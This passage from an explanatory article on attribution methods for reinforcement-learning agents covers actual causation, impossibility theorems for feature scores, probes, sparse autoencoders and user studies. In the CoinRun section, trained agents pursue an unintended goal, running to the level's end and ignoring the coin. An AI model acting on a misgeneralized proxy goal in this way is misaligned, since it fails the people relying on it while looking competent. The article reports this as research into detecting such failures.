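$H_2$ is false in the actual flight. If we keep it false and remove the first gust, the drone doesn't crash, so the first gust is a cause. The bias is a cause because the drone lands safely without it. Removing the second gust never prevents the crash, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so the second gust isn't a cause.

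Much of this success comes from the extra variables. Without $H_1$ and $H_2$, the definition treats the two gusts alike, counting the pair as a cause but neither gust by itself. Scores can also handle pre-emption if the target specifies how the crash happened, but the analyst has to know which details to include. If the target is changed to "a crash during the first gust", the bias, first gust and second gust get leave-one-out scores of 1, 1 and 0 and Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which agree with the definition. The definition's results also depend on which variables the analyst includes. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning and a dropped match each suffice to start a forest fire, and adding a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning" makes the lightning the only cause.

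Holding variables at their actual values also resembles frozen replay and can give the same odd results. For the drone that steered against a gust, removing the gust but keeping the steering led to a crash, so the definition counts the gust as a cause of the safe landing. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival. Halpern accepts that this seems unreasonable and corrects for it using judgements about what is normal.

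### When scores do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many popular methods, two conclusions engineers often draw from scores don't follow: that increasing a feature with a positive score would increase the target, and that the target doesn't respond to a feature with a score of zero.

Suppose a drone's policy has one input, airspeed, and sets the throttle to 0.5 at the current airspeed of 10 metres per second and to 0.3 at a baseline of 0. If scores have to add up to the difference in throttle from the baseline, the airspeed's score is 0.2. The score is the same whether the policy raises the throttle from 0.45 to 0.55 as the airspeed goes from 9 to 11 or lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45, so an engineer can't tell from the score which way the throttle would move if the airspeed changed.

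The theorem covers every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the current output minus the average output over a baseline, which is the efficiency property of Shapley values. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the usual marginal form of SHAP have both properties.

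The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the engineer is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

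Suppose an engineer uses a feature's score to decide between two behaviours, such as a rising and a falling throttle. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all policies with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest over all policies with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 for one and 0 for the other. "No better than guessing" means that no way of using the score can guarantee a better result than these. Scores may still do better than guessing in practice, because real policies may be much simpler than the worst case.

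Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how often the problem arises. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the sign of a complete and linear score differed from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and used scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the models was an agent, so the size of the problem for trained policies is unknown.

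The theorem does not apply to some tasks. Most methods describe a linear model correctly, and gradients describe the effects of sufficiently small changes. An engineer can also test the model directly at many nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in ten features can change the output by more than 1%. Their calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

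Some questions need far fewer tests. In the corridor example, winds 2 and 3 both had a Shapley value of 0.3 for the crash. These equal scores don't show which wind would have to be weakened by 30% to prevent the crash, but two reruns do. Weakening wind 3 by that amount moves the drone's final position from 1.2 to 1.02 metres and prevents the crash. Weakening wind 2 by the same amount moves it only to 1.14 metres, and the drone still crashes.

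The theorem doesn't rule out using Shapley values to divide a difference from a baseline, but using them to predict a different change is a mistake. The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out, because leave-one-out isn't complete, but that method also gives the airspeed a score of 0.2 and is no better at predicting the effect of a small change. The problem can arise even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring features in groups avoids it.

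### Seeking the coin or running to the end

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was the only source of reward. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

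The training levels could not have revealed this, because seeking the coin and running to the end led to the same behaviour there. Importance scores based on those levels cannot reveal it either. Under the conditional rule, hiding the coin in a picture that shows the end wall changes nothing, because every matching picture from training also contains a coin. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the right would therefore get the same scores if they acted alike in training. To tell them apart, the analyst needs a change that takes the agent outside its training levels, such as moving the coin.

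The success rate alone can be misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that it was partly seeking coins, because a baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, as the coin is often on the way. When the trained agent missed the coin, it ran past it.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate, which the training algorithm learns alongside the policy. Gradient maps of this estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers concluded that the maps couldn't rule out some role for the coin. They got a clearer answer from a controlled comparison across 950 images from different stages of the levels. The average value was much higher near the end, and showing or hiding the coin made no significant difference.

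They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall and following that estimate would have meant stopping there. The policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to expect a reward at the wall. Even scores that described the value estimate perfectly would therefore have been a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

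These agents differed from coin-seekers on some inputs, so the right experiment could reveal the difference. But if two policies give the same output for *every* input, no score computed only from inputs and outputs can distinguish them. For example, one drone might search through possible routes while another looks up a stored turn for each situation. If both always make the same turns, integrated gradients must give them the same scores, because implementation invariance is one of the method's axioms.

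Such a difference can matter even though the two drones would fly identically and a complete description of their behaviour could leave it out. Nobody can test every input, and knowing how a policy works can help an engineer predict what it will do in untested situations. Further training could also change the two drones in different ways.

### Scores for features inside the network

Analysts can apply the same scoring methods to the network's internal activations instead of its inputs. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. They wrote the value function as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ contains the activations of one hidden layer and $F$ is the rest of the network. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero then divide $V(x) - F(0)$ among the activations. They combined these scores into a few features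 and looked at the pictures that activated each feature most. Some features responded to coins, some to enemies and some to buzzsaws, which kill the player.

Examining a network's hidden features adds information that a map of the pixels lacks. In one example, the agent's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. A pixel map could highlight the area responsible, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, but the hidden features showed that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin.

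To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the network so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction among the activations, the edit multiplies them by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which removes the part along $v$ and leaves the rest. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
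|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly affected the expected hazard. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the increase in the last column.) But when the buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent died on them in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent still avoided many buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

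Scores for hidden features have some of the same problems as scores for inputs. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. A network could raise its value estimate there by 2% either by adding 1% for each or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall. The scores would differ, but the estimates in ordinary levels would be nearly the same. Hidden features can also be hard to interpret. For agents trained on only 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable, compared with 70–96% for agents trained on 100,000 levels.

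### Plans and named features

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. A network that plays it well might plan ahead or rely on learned rules of thumb, and a map of the important boxes wouldn't show which. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the agent's internal activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes also predicted the agent's future steps.

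The probes did far better than similar classifiers trained on the board itself, which suggests that the agent had already computed this information. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the agent revised these paths when a route turned out to be blocked. A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the agent's internal representations, which steered it into forming and carrying out different plans. This intervention makes the evidence for planning much stronger than the probes alone would.

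Probes find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from the activations and tries to describe each activation with only a few of them. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained one on robot policies by minimising

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

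Here $h$ is an activation vector, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, and $\alpha_i \ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The MIND method gives a feature a name such as "gripper near the bowl" if that description is true almost every time the feature is active, then checks the name on new runs.

When a robot closes its gripper before reaching a bowl, an observer can't tell whether it misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near the bowl" isn't, MIND classifies the error as an early decision to close. To test whether features affect behaviour, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at a time at a high value while the policy OpenVLA controlled a simulated robot. For 12 of 14 movements, the share of steps in the named direction was 0 to 0.25 without this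 change and 0.92 to 1 with it.

MIND explains a failure using an alarm that scores each moment by a weighted sum of the features' recent activity, so the score divides exactly into one contribution per feature. These contributions explain why the alarm went off, but not necessarily why the robot failed, since a feature can be a reliable sign of failure without causing it. Holding a feature high shows that it can move the arm, but to establish that it caused a particular failure, an engineer would have to correct it in that run and see whether the robot succeeds.

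Researchers disagree about how well such features generalise. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work that classed at most one in ten features of robot policies as general and the rest as tied to particular scenes. They attribute the low share to averaging each frame's activations before training the autoencoder. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) still warns against assuming that features separate concepts perfectly, and selects features by how well they match events in recorded runs. In a much smaller setting, *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found features that matched the strategy of an agent learning a hidden sorting rule by trial and error.

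### Training, reward and blame

An attribution for one run normally takes the policy as given. In CoinRun, it could show that the end wall influenced the agent, but not how training had taught the agent to run there. Finding that cause requires changing the training and comparing the resulting agents. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the new agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere in new levels. The reward was the same throughout, so the lack of variety in the training levels was a large part of the cause.

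The learning algorithm can also cause a strange prediction. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a strategy-game agent that expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, the agent sometimes chose actions at random and hit its allies. The algorithm, SARSA, included the penalties for such future accidents in its value estimates. The random actions stopped after training, but the estimates stayed the same. An attribution could have located the strange prediction in a particular game, but the researchers had to examine the algorithm to explain it.

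Even a complete list of causes wouldn't settle who is to blame. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns down only because both happen. Both are actual causes, with leave-one-out scores of 1 and Shapley values of 1/2, but only the arsonist can be blamed. The drone's sensor bias scores 2/3 whether the manufacturer hid the defect, a technician skipped a calibration or no one could have detected the fault.

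An investigator can make the technician's decision a feature and compare it with what a careful technician would have done, just as reference drivers served as the benchmark for autonomous cars. That comparison would show whether proper care could have prevented the crash. But the scores can't supply the standard of care, which comes from law, contracts or professional practice.

### Do importance displays help people?

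Anderson and colleagues used the strategy game in a controlled experiment with 124 people who had no training in AI. They showed participants 14 decisions in which the agent had to attack one of four areas. One group saw saliency maps, and another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the game, the agent's action and the score. Participants predicted each action before seeing it and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

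People who saw both displays described the agent significantly better than the control group did ($p = 0.005$). The evidence of a benefit was stronger for the reward bars ($p = 0.012$) than for the saliency maps ($p = 0.086$) when comparing everyone who saw each display with everyone who didn't. People also noticed different things depending on which display they saw. Only eight people noticed the agent's exaggerated fear of hurting its allies, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen the saliency maps.

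Better descriptions didn't lead to consistently better predictions. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. On two others, every group did worse than random guessing, and no group improved over time. People with both displays ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Because participants predicted each action before seeing its explanation, the experiment tested what they had learned from earlier decisions. It doesn't show whether a map of the current situation would have helped.

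In an earlier experiment with a Pac-Man agent, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that plain screenshots were as useful as object saliency maps of the current situation for predicting the agent's behaviour. The results varied widely between situations, so the maps may help in some. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2020 study with the same four conditions as Anderson and colleagues used. People again understood the agent better with reward bars, and some may again have had too much information. The 2020 study may be the same experiment as Anderson and colleagues', so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

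A newer approach describes the results of simulated changes in words instead of displaying scores. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, in which a language model queries a driving simulator and writes an explanation from the results. The queries can cover what would happen if a vehicle were absent or acted differently. Across ten driving scenarios, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested. For four of them, it also improved predictions of the car's goal by 23%.

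However, another language model judged the explanations and made the predictions. A language model can read a long explanation without running out of time, so the results don't show whether AXIS would avoid the overload that Anderson and colleagues found in people.
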